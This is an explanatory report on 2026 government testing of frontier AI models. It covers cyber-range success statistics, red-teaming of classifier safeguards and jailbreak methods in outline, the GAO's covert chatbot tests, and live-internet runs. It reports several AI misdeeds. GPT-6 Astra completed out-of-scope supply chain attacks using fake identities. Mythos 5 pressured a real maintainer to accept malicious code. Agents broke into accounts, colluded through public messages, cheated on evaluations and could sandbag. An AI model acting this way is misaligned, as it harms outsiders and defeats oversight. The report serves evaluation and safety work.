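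A misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than UK AISI intended, letting them reach protected internal systems from the beginning, though without login credentials. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute as calling this "a position of assumed compromise". The result is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a well-protected network of this kind once they are inside, and much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. UK AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

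### What ten attempts can show

Successes on The Last Ones rose from 3 out of 10 attempts to 6 out of 10 in a month. With so few attempts, luck could account for much of the increase.

A 95 per cent Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For a success rate p in n attempts, with z = 1.96, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

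For 3 out of 10, p is 0.3 and n is 10. The interval is centred on 0.356 and extends 0.248 either side, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 60 per cent. The same calculation for 6 out of 10 gives about 31 to 83 per cent, so a true rate of 45 per cent would fit both results.

| Model | Range | Solved | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
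| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

Two models can differ even when their intervals overlap, so it helps to calculate how often chance alone would produce such a gap. One version of Mythos Preview succeeded three times and the other six. If they were equally good, chance would split the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37 per cent of the time. UK AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30 and 60 per cent.

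Even so, the newer version is probably better, because it also solved Cooling Tower, which the earlier one could not. The average number of steps is useful too, since an attempt that stops at step 30 counts for more than one that stops at step 5.

Ten attempts are enough for some purposes. One success shows that a model can do the task under those conditions, so Kimi K3's single success showed that it could take over a small, weakly defended network. Large differences between models also show up in small samples. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts at Zero Energy. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol made only two attempts and failed both, the chance that both failures among those 14 attempts would be Sol's is 1 in 91 if the models are equally good. But the two Astra models can't be ranked by their success rates on Zero Energy, since neither failed a completed run, so they can be compared there only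 on time and cost.

### What GPT-6 Astra did outside its instructions

Testers also need to know what a capable model does when nobody has asked it to attack. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, UK AISI gave the model a simulated security test with a limited scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2 per cent of runs the model completed a supply chain attack on targets outside that scope, by tampering with software that others rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. The attacks included using fake identities to deceive simulated developers, and none touched live systems.

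If Astra and Sol had the same number of runs, each had at least 48, the smallest number that could produce both percentages. With 48 runs each, the Wilson intervals are about 18–43 per cent for Astra and 2–17 per cent for Sol. These intervals do not overlap, so the evidence for this difference is much stronger than for the one between the two versions of Mythos Preview.

It is less clear how far Astra knowingly exceeded its instructions. It often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Some of the 29.2 per cent may therefore result from the carelessly worded reply. Ambiguity can't explain all of it, because Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed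 local systems were in scope.

UK AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, so the 29.2 per cent figure does not describe the product customers get. It also doesn't predict how the model would behave on the real internet, though UK AISI thinks it "possible" that the model would try the same thing outside a simulation, partly because of earlier incidents, including unauthorised actions by agents in its own live-internet tests that July.

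### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

Most of CAISI's published evaluations are of Chinese models. The administration's AI Action Plan directs it to research leading Chinese models and publish the results. These models are also easier to write about. Their developers had already released them, so CAISI had no launch plans to protect. Most are also open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so CAISI could test DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own servers without an agreement with their developers. The reports include American models for comparison.

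| Published | Chinese model | American models compared | Main capability finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on agentic tasks |
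| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About 8 months behind the frontier |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Overall similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025); in cyber, to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, tested with UK AISI | Leading American cyber models | Reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against 28.5 |

The first of these evaluations had the widest scope, as CAISI ran 19 benchmarks and looked at security, cost and political content as well as capability. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak, that model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese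 Communist Party narratives as the American models. Lutnick claimed that "American AI dominates" when he announced the report.

The later reports are more technical, and American models do not always come out ahead in them. In September 2025 CAISI found that an American model did similar work to DeepSeek's best for 35 per cent less. By May 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match on ability and price. In its December 2025 report, CAISI scored Kimi K2 Thinking above GPT-5 on one of two mathematics benchmarks, 93 per cent to 92, but below it on both cyber benchmarks, 40 to 74 and 51 to 66. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when tested in Chinese, but only 7 per cent in English.

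In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, including when CAISI added public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop exploits step by step without the malicious framing. CAISI points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so the model's capability matters more than whether it refuses.

CAISI and UK AISI ran their first joint pre-release tests in late 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then on OpenAI's o1. They later assessed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together, publishing their findings a week after the model's release and a few days before its weights were due to be released. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than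 the estimates for other models.

The two institutes' estimates of how far Chinese models lag differ in scope, and are closer than they appear. CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro covers five subjects, while UK AISI's estimate that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are four to seven months behind the closed frontier covers only cyber tasks. In CAISI's cyber tests, GLM-5.2 matched a model about four months older, which is within UK AISI's range.

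### Why the scores can mislead

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. UK AISI stressed that the Zero Energy results show the least the Astra models can do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists a better scaffold, a bigger budget and a human guiding the agent as changes that could improve those results. With the same changes, GPT-5.6 Sol might also have solved the range.

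Short test windows make weak elicitation more likely. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so 12 consecutive runs would take about three weeks. Testers can run attempts in parallel if they have the computing power, but they still wait almost two days to learn that a prompt or tool was badly chosen. An evaluator with less than a week could correct such a mistake perhaps two or three times. UK AISI's published tool, optstop, helps a little by stopping tests whose results are already precise and continuing those whose results are still uncertain.

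The lack of defenders, by contrast, makes attacks look easier than they would be in practice. The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automated protection on its computers but no security team to investigate and respond. UK AISI had also turned off one Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that most organisations have.

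Some of those omissions could mean that real networks are harder to attack than the simulated one, and others that they are easier. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test was not proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The lack of defenders in the test offers little reassurance to an organisation that doesn't monitor its network at night.

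Cheating can also inflate a score. An agent might find the answer left somewhere in the test system and submit it without carrying out the attack. This would be scored as a success, so testers have to read the transcripts as well as check the score. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested, and can learn a lot about the tester. In April 2026 UK AISI put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) on its research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified UK AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

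This matters less for a test like Zero Energy, where the testers have told the model to attack and it succeeds, than for the Astra simulation, which was meant to show how the model behaves when left to itself. UK AISI named the model's awareness of the simulation as that study's main limitation. A model that spots the simulation might behave better than it would in real use, or it might attack more freely because nobody can get hurt. A model might also mistake a real situation for a simulation. After the July incident, UK AISI was uncertain how far the model involved had recognised that it was acting against real people, according to a passage from its technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

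A model could also deliberately do badly on a test, which evaluators call sandbagging. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), Astra could underperform on evaluations without detection when OpenAI's researchers instructed it to evade monitoring. This shows that the model can sandbag, but not that it does so unprompted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. For a government tester, the possibility of sandbagging mainly makes a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, because a model can hide an ability but can't fake a working exploit that the testers have checked.

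## Tests of safeguards: how red teams look for jailbreaks

A safeguard test measures what a user can get out of a product as sold, which a capability test with the protections reduced or removed can't show. The two results can differ widely, as with the model that Anthropic released as two products on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners with its cyber safeguards lifted, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 wrote a full working exploit for flaws in the Firefox browser in 88 per cent of trials. A Fable 5 customer who asked for the same exploit would normally get an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that succeeded in 9 per cent.

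A refusal alone doesn't show whether a model could have done the task, so Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards mostly on tasks that two older models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could usually complete. The tasks included exploiting vulnerabilities, developing ransomware and compromising a target system. When Fable 5 failed at one, the safeguards were the likely reason.

### The layers of protection

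Developers protect a model in layers, beginning with refusal training and safety classifiers. Fable 5's classifiers work in two stages: a probe (a small detector that reads the model's internal activations) screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. Account controls limit who can use a model and let the developer ban people. Monitoring means reviewing past traffic for misuse, including attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that the company would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days for this purpose.

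An attacker who gets past one safeguard may still be stopped by another. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak and pointed to its classifiers. A prompt that stops the model from refusing leaves a separate classifier running, so a jailbreak report is of little use unless it states which safeguards were on.

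### The safety margin

A stricter classifier misses fewer harmful requests but wrongly blocks more harmless ones. Suppose a service gets 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. On a lenient setting, its classifier blocks 90 of the harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. On a strict setting, it blocks 99 harmful requests and 4,000 harmless ones. The strict setting therefore misses one harmful request instead of ten, but blocks 3,500 more harmless ones.

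Anthropic chose strict safeguards for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that the company blocks in case a few are dangerous. Fable 5's margin was much larger than in any of the company's earlier launches. At launch, the safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average, counting both false alarms and real misuse. Anthropic diverted most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. It knew this would frustrate legitimate biologists, but judged that misuse in their field could be catastrophic.

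For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

- prohibited uses, such as ransomware, which help attackers far more than defenders;
- high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits, which security professionals also do with permission;
- low-risk dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find;
- benign use, such as debugging.

Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block everything in the prohibited and high-risk categories. They also block a large share of low-risk requests and, by mistake, some benign ones. The boundaries between categories move over time, because many models may be able to find a vulnerability next year that only one can find today.

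With a larger margin, more jailbreaks will unblock only harmless work. Anthropic calls these minor jailbreaks, and it classified the Amazon finding that preceded the June restriction as one. A tester who gets past a classifier therefore also has to show that the output was dangerous.

### What testers record

Testers record the hours they spent on a jailbreak, the number of attempts, the success rate and the range of tasks it unblocked. These measures would distinguish a prompt found in two hours that works nine times out of ten on every task tried from one that took three weeks to find and works once in 50 tries on a single task. The draft severity scale that Anthropic proposed in July 2026 also includes breadth and effort.

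Effort includes skill as well as time. A jailbreak that an expert must rebuild for each new target is much less useful to a criminal than one that anybody can paste in. Recording how many alarms the team set off while developing the attack also helps, since a real attacker might lose an account by setting them off.

After the developer fixes a weakness, the testers attack again. They need to vary the attack as well as repeat it, because a fix may stop the exact prompt they reported but let a slightly different one through. The fix may also introduce new weaknesses or block more ordinary work than before.

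### The joint work published in September 2025

CAISI and UK AISI worked this way with OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies published accounts in September 2025. According to UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the work is meant to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers strengthen their systems.

Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the system it uses to detect and stop jailbreaks, and they tested it on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it as Anthropic added protections. They also had descriptions of the safeguards' design, a list of known weaknesses and the specific requests that Anthropic prohibited. They could see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they knew how close a request came to getting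 through, while a customer learns only whether it did.

The government red teams used hidden instructions to mislead the classifiers, and disguised harmful text so that the classifiers didn't recognise it. They also built software that kept improving a weak jailbreak until it became a universal one. Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually, but after one universal jailbreak it redesigned the safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness, because a patch would have stopped only that attack.

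OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes more than a dozen vulnerability reports from UK AISI on its protections against biological misuse. Some of the reports concerned configuration errors that let harmful material in or out of the product without triggering moderation. OpenAI changed the product's software, corrected the way it enforced its policies and retrained parts of its classifiers. It also tested its improved monitoring against universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found.

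UK AISI judged that OpenAI's safeguards became substantially stronger during the work. Towards the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably detect anyone who tried this, and that it would then ban them. This is plausible but remains a prediction, because OpenAI had switched off the ban system for UK AISI's tests. An attacker might also spread the work over many accounts.

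CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent tested a different kind of safeguard, which protects the user from outsiders. The attack could have let someone remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. It relied on two software flaws that CAISI at first thought were useless to an attacker. The flaws became dangerous only when combined with hijacking the agent, so a tester who rated each flaw separately would have underestimated both.

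NIST also credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements" at the two companies. But neither company published jailbreak success rates from before and after the fixes, so outsiders can't tell how much harder the safeguards became to break.

### The red-teaming of Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The outside red teams it worked with had not found one for long agentic tasks either, though Anthropic disclosed that UK AISI "has made progress towards one" in a brief initial test.

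According to UK AISI's account in the system card, the institute tested the final launch version of the cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, its red team developed a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about cyber-attacks, on topics such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of an attack with software tools, but did not reliably get it to complete a long task. UK AISI was still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model.

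This fits Anthropic's description of "progress", though the launch announcement doesn't mention how quickly the first success came. The announcement defines a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards, and the system card defines it as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks. UK AISI's jailbreak was unreliable on long tasks, so it met neither definition, though it might have met one limited to single questions.

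| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions; some multi-step attacks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five on another | One Firefox exploit, several simpler tasks |
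| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | None |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not published | Uneven blocking of borderline requests; no task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful single request answered |
| Anthropic's automated red-teamer | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |

Most of the documented effort went into a public bounty, in which people attacked a stand-in model, Opus 4.8, behind the same classifier and a similar probe. Anthropic estimates that participants spent 1,000 hours on it. Across 100,000 attempts, that averages about 36 seconds each, so many were probably quick tries. Participants couldn't automate their attacks on a large scale or rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic lists these limits and adds that both successful jailbreaks were on simpler tasks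 that also have legitimate uses.

UK AISI's result is a better guide than the unnamed partner's to how the safeguards would hold up against a capable attacker. UK AISI built its own attack and got answers within hours. Fable 5 answered none of the partner's harmful single requests, but the partner used public jailbreaks, which a developer can study and train against in advance.

The clearest comparison between models comes from the automated red-teamer, an AI agent that breaks a task into smaller pieces and can go back when the safeguards block it. It completed 73 per cent of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57 per cent with Opus 4.8 and 5 per cent with Fable 5. Fable 5's safeguards were evidently much stronger against this kind of attack, but the tasks were mostly simple, and Anthropic cautions that they don't represent real cyber use.

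Three days after the launch, Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own teams had red-teamed the safeguards for "thousands of hours in total". Quartz (2026) reported that none had found a universal jailbreak. The total suggests longer government testing than the published record supports, since UK AISI's reported results came from only a few days. The system card names no American agency among those that attacked the cyber safeguards, though its unnamed partner could be one. It is therefore unclear which part of the US government tested the safeguards before launch, and for how long.

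UK AISI warned that its timings don't measure how robust Fable 5's safeguards are compared with others. It had a short testing period and had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. UK AISI worked for only two or three days while still adjusting its tools, so it did not fully test that expectation.

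### Why a 99 per cent filter can fail

If a filter stops 99 per cent of harmful attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With 500 attempts, the chance is over 99 per cent.

Fable 5's classifiers did about as well as this imaginary filter in an ordinary run of ExploitBench, the browser-exploit benchmark. The prompts in that run weren't designed to evade the classifiers, which flagged 407 of 410 attempts after an average of 27 turns.

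Real attempts are not independent. Suppose the filter always stops 99 per cent of wordings and never stops the other 1 per cent. Someone who picks one wording at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 1 per cent chance of success, whereas someone who picks a wording at random each time has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Skilled attackers do better because they learn from their failures. Once a wording works, they can use it again or pass it on, so the next success takes much less effort.

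Monitoring helps the developer by letting it ban attackers before they succeed. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, and each blocked attempt carries a 5 per cent chance of a ban. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being banned is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17 per cent. An attacker would therefore need about six accounts on average to succeed, so monitoring is much less effective if new accounts are easy to get. This reasoning underlies Anthropic's stated aim of making jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

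The harm of what gets through also matters. A filter that misses 1 per cent of requests for simple scripts may allow less harm than one that misses a single request for a powerful new exploit. Attacks that take many steps are also harder to complete than those that need a single answer. If a jailbreak works on 90 per cent of steps, a 20-step attack succeeds only about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). If the attacker can rewind and retry each blocked step once, with the same odds, the figure rises to about 82 per cent. The public bounty's ban on rewinding may therefore have made the safeguards look considerably stronger than they are against an attacker who can rewind.

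### What "none found" can support

A red team that finds no jailbreak can still estimate an upper limit on how often attempts succeed. After n independent failures, the true success rate is probably below about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. For the private bounty, which had 2,000 submissions and no successes, the limit is about 0.15 per cent. If the true rate were that high, another 2,000 submissions would have about a 95 per cent chance of including a success.

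Even this limit applies only to attempts like those already made, by people with similar skills and tools. For universal jailbreaks, counting teams makes more sense than counting attempts, because a team needs to succeed only once. Apart from the bounties, the table lists five outside organisations, none of which found a universal jailbreak. If they were a fair sample of skilled attackers and all made a serious attempt, a sixth could still have up to a 45 per cent chance of finding one (1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45).

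When red teams find no jailbreak, the result is still useful evidence of how much work finding one would take. The Fable 5 tests make it likely that a skilled team would need more than a few days to find a universal jailbreak for long cyber tasks, at least with the methods then available. The tests can't establish that no such jailbreak exists, and Anthropic accepts that making any model fully resistant is probably impossible.

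A new attack method can also make an earlier test result out of date. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts had produced no universal jailbreak of Anthropic's defences by January 2026. The next month, UK AISI developed a new attack method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Trajectory Labs later spent about five days trying it on safeguards like Fable 5's. The lab found no universal jailbreak, but it got answers to some individual requests and made limited progress on agentic tasks. As of 30 June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and expert red teams were still looking for one.

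## Tests of models already in public use

Anthropic invited most of the red teams that attacked Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. After release, a tester can sign up as an ordinary customer and get the same product as everyone else, and the developer can neither help nor prepare. Testers can also give a model access to the real internet and see how it treats people who aren't part of the test. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's watchdog, covertly tested four chatbots as a customer would use them. UK AISI gave AI agents open internet access during a cyber test, and some of them acted against real people.

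### The GAO's covert tests

The GAO has long run covert tests of federal agencies. *Investigative Operations*, a 2007 GAO statement, describes how investigators used counterfeit documents to bring radioactive material across the US border, and argues that such operations show Congress how agencies perform under "live" conditions. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) describes the AI tests as a departure from the GAO's usual reviews of government work.

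Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked the GAO how people could misuse commercial AI. Its report, GAO-27-108814, is dated 16 October 2026 and came out on 18 November. Investigators used survey and web traffic data to pick four widely used American platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), they tested the spring 2026 consumer versions: the GPT-5 series, Claude 4, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4. They posed as ordinary users, and the developers didn't know about the tests.

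The GAO randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a mass-casualty attack with an explosive device, and the other two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. All four platforms' safeguards responded, but MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators got past them and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours. The GAO withheld its prompts and did not disclose which platform produced which plan.

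Investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience. They checked the plans through research, site visits and expert interviews, and judged them "largely viable". Some answers contained mistakes, such as inaccurate maps, and the GAO did not test every instruction. "Viable" therefore means that a plan looked workable to people who knew the subject, and the GAO did not claim that an actual attack would succeed.

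Because the testing was covert, it also showed how the companies' monitoring worked in practice. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. UK AISI's 2025 tests of OpenAI's safeguards could not show how monitoring worked in practice because they were run with the ban system off.

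### The developers' replies

According to AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can use misrepresentation to get harmful content out of an AI system. The company objected that the tests captured a single point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and gave no basis for comparing platforms. The GAO agreed with all three points.

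Scenarios were assigned at random, so investigators could not choose the one that a platform would handle worst. But each platform was tested only once, and there were two different scenarios, so a platform that held out for ten hours was not necessarily safer than one that gave way after two. If one platform gave way in half of such sessions and another in 80 per cent, the GAO would need about 39 sessions with each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At up to 12 hours a session, testing those two platforms could take more than 900 hours.

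Anthropic also questioned whether AI had given the investigators any advantage over ordinary web searches. To find out, the GAO would have needed a second group of investigators to do the same task with only a search engine. The GAO told Anthropic that a controlled comparison would be useful, but that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its investigation.

OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT had refused many requests or offered safer answers, and asked which details in the plans came from ChatGPT and which from investigators or outside research. The GAO referred to its methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information usable in an attack. OpenAI later took the requests that had produced 325 of the responses and replayed them on GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more and offered safer alternatives. The GAO's report contains no verification of this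 result by anyone outside the company. A replay also favours the newer model, because a real attacker would reword the request after each refusal.

Google replied that the tests had used earlier models, and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it had since strengthened its safeguards. Both replies are reasonable, but neither company disputed the result for the versions customers were using that spring.

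The tests are therefore good evidence that a persistent user could get past the safeguards on all four platforms. They are much weaker evidence that AI made users more capable, because the investigators already had expertise and nobody measured what they could have done without AI. Homeland Security News Wire argues that how much the safeguards' failure matters depends on the other defences against an attack, most of which it considers unfinished.

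### UK AISI's live-internet runs in July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July, UK AISI ran a capture-the-flag challenge 122 times with seven models to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The institute also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Nobody could buy the models in the configurations that UK AISI tested.

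In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Mythos 5, and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The intervals in the table use the same Wilson method as those for the cyber ranges.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions | 95% Wilson interval for runs |
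|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 | 1–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0–8% |

If Mythos 5 and Sol were equally prone to this behaviour, chance would divide the ten runs at least this unevenly about 2 per cent of the time. But that calculation, like the intervals, assumes that the runs were independent, and they were not. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents used both. Thubron reports in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that one of Sol's two actions was to break into an account that another agent had created. Mythos 5 was probably more prone to this behaviour than Sol, but the evidence is weaker than the table makes it look.

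In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, apparently as a way into the system it was supposed to attack. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

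Flaws in the test partly explain the behaviour. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the intended scope. UK AISI also hadn't told the agents what they must not do on the internet. However, some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

### Whether Mythos 5 took its targets for real people

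On 23 October UK AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), a follow-up on how Mythos 5 had reasoned about its targets. The researchers recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it had said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

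In these experiments, the researchers gave the model a summary of its earlier actions, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that these edits did not reduce the rate of attacks. The model's faulty arguments also always favoured the conclusion that its targets were simulated, whereas honest confusion would probably have produced some errors in the other direction.

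Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the original transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of them, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The replays show that the attack was not a one-off accident. But they start from a point Mythos 5 had already reached, so they can't show how often another model would get there by itself.

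Anthropic and UK AISI both found that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the newer models recognise tests more often. More simulations of the same kind can't easily settle the question, since models may recognise those too. The July runs avoided this problem but harmed the people the agents targeted. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend the safer approach of treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in one.

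### What the two designs imply for testing before release

| | GAO, spring 2026 | UK AISI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it tested | Consumer chatbots with safeguards on | Agents with cyber classifiers off |
| Where the harmful aim came from | Investigators posing as customers | The agents' own attempts to finish the task |
| Size | One test on each of four platforms | 122 runs across seven models |
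| Result | Usable information from all four | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs |
| Main limit | No comparison with ordinary web search | Unclear how far it applies to products as sold |

Testing before release has to cover both misuse by malicious users, which the GAO tested for, and agents going out of bounds on legitimate tasks. A good result on one is little evidence about the other. A chatbot that fails the GAO's test may never do anything harmful without a malicious user, and even excellent protection against such users may not keep an agent within bounds on a legitimate task.

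The GAO's results are compatible with the improvements that CAISI and UK AISI reported in 2025, because OpenAI's part of that work concerned biological misuse and the GAO tested other subjects. Conventional explosives are not among CAISI's three usual subjects, and the NSA's benchmark covers only cyber capability, so a model could go through both American reviews without anyone testing it on the GAO's first scenario. Covert tests after release are a useful check on such gaps because they need no agreement with the developer, but customers already have the product by then. Hassan wants stronger safeguards before release and plans early hearings on AI when she takes over the Senate's homeland security committee in January.

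Pre-release tests can also miss rare behaviour. Unsanctioned behaviour appeared in only 10 of UK AISI's 122 runs, some of them probably influenced by others, so a ten-run test could easily have missed it. Short tests may also miss behaviour that emerges during long-running work inside a company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour emerged only during monitored internal use. It concludes that tests before deployment remain necessary, but that control should depend more on staged deployment and live monitoring.

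Testing before public release may also come too late for some risks. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge while companies are still developing their models. An agent with internet access can harm outsiders before its developer has decided whether to release it.

### How evaluators can keep a test from causing harm

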